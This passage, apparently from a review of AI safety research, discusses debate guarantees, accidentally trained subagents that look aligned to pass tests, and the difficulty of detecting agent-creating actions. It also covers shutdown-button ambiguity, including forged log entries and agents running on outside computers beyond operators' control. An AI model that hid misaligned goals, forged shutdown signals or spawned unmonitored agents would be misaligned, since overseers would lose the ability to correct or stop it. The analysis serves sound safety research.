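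An earlier preprint of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so a particular verdict can still be wrong, which is a serious limitation when deciding whether to switch on one particular system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle systematic errors in human judgement and information that debaters hide in the pieces. For mathematical claims, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument, they suggest using computer-checkable proofs and keeping debate for less exact questions.

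### Agents inside a trained network

All of these methods need a list of parts to check, but a network may contain agents that nobody put there. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "subsystem alignment" for the general problem of how to be a unified agent whose subsystems don't work against each other or the whole.

Suppose an AI whose goal is to save the world creates a subagent to raise money. The subagent's only goal is to make money, so it may suggest plans that look like ordinary business but would destroy the world for a larger profit. If designers had created the subagent deliberately, they would at least know which part of the system to check for such plans.

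Subagents can also arise by accident. *Embedded Agency* points out that any search through a rich enough set of possibilities may find something that is itself searching for ways to reach a goal. Training a large network is such a search. If the resulting subagent's goal differs from the one the developers intended, it has a reason to look aligned. Good test results are therefore weak evidence against such a subagent, since a network containing one could pass the same tests as a harmless network.

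Lee and colleagues' theorem on logarithmic pooling implies that many different sets of subagents could produce the same overall behaviour. To identify which subagents are present, investigators would therefore have to examine the network's internal workings. Researchers could test a detection method by planting a subagent with a goal they have chosen and asking investigators who don't know the goal to find it. Success would show that the method can find planted subagents, but subagents that arose during training might be harder to recognise.

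### Which actions create an agent

In Nayebi's model, an agent can launch another only through one explicit action, and the state of the world includes a list of all active subagents. A real system has such a list only if someone maintains it. Hudson's recursive transformation also takes the set of agent-creating actions as given.

Many ordinary actions are borderline cases. An AI might schedule a program to run every night, leave instructions in a shared file for a later model, or persuade a supplier to assign an agent to a job. Too narrow a definition misses some of these, but a very broad one would cover almost every email.

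Even an accurate detector would leave a lot of work. Suppose an AI takes a million actions, of which 1,000 create an agent, and the detector misclassifies 1% of each kind of action. It would wrongly flag 9,990 ordinary actions, leaving people to sort through nearly 11,000 reports. It would also miss 10 created agents, and so would an abort that relied on the resulting list.

Operators can avoid part of this problem by controlling the resources that agents need. If every program on their computers requires authorisation that expires, operators don't have to decide which programs are agents. This doesn't protect against agents that run on someone else's computers.

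### What counts as pressing the button

The operators and every part of the system must also agree on when someone has pressed the shutdown button. Hudson's definition of corrigibility uses a function that returns 1 if a signal came through a designated channel and 0 otherwise. The theorems take this function as given, but a real system has to learn or measure it.

Suppose the operators count the button as pressed when an authorised person uses it to stop the system. One part reads the voltage on the button's wire, and another reads a log of button presses.

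| Event | Operators | Part that reads the wire | Part that reads the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer presses the button | Pressed | Pressed | Pressed |
| A cleaner knocks against the button | Not pressed | Pressed | Pressed |
| An engineer presses the button, but the wire has broken | Pressed | Not pressed | Not pressed |
| Another agent adds a false entry to the log | Not pressed | Not pressed | Pressed |

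Simply pressing the button in a test would not reveal any of these differences. They could be dangerous in Wentworth and Lorell's veto design, whose contract gives the shutdown subagent full control if someone presses the button and the task subagent full control if nobody does. If the task subagent read the wire and the shutdown subagent read the log, a log entry that falsely recorded a press would lead each to conclude that it was in charge.

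A verifier can look for such disagreements by staging unusual events and recording how each part interprets them. Hudson's first grid world tested only a simple case, because the experiment fixed in advance which shutdown tile was official, and the agent never had to interpret a damaged or forged signal.

Measures of whether the off-switch works have gaps too. Nayebi's measure penalises an agent for changing people's access to the switch. If people couldn't reach the switch in the first place, their access hasn't changed and the agent incurs no penalty. The verifier therefore has to check both that the switch works at the start and that the agent leaves it alone.

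Even when a shutdown button works and everyone understands it, someone still has to use it well. Nayebi proves this with an example in which the overseer approves every action. Each action is worth −2 to people and shutting down would be worth −1, so the agent does harm even though it always waits for approval, tells the truth and would stop if asked.
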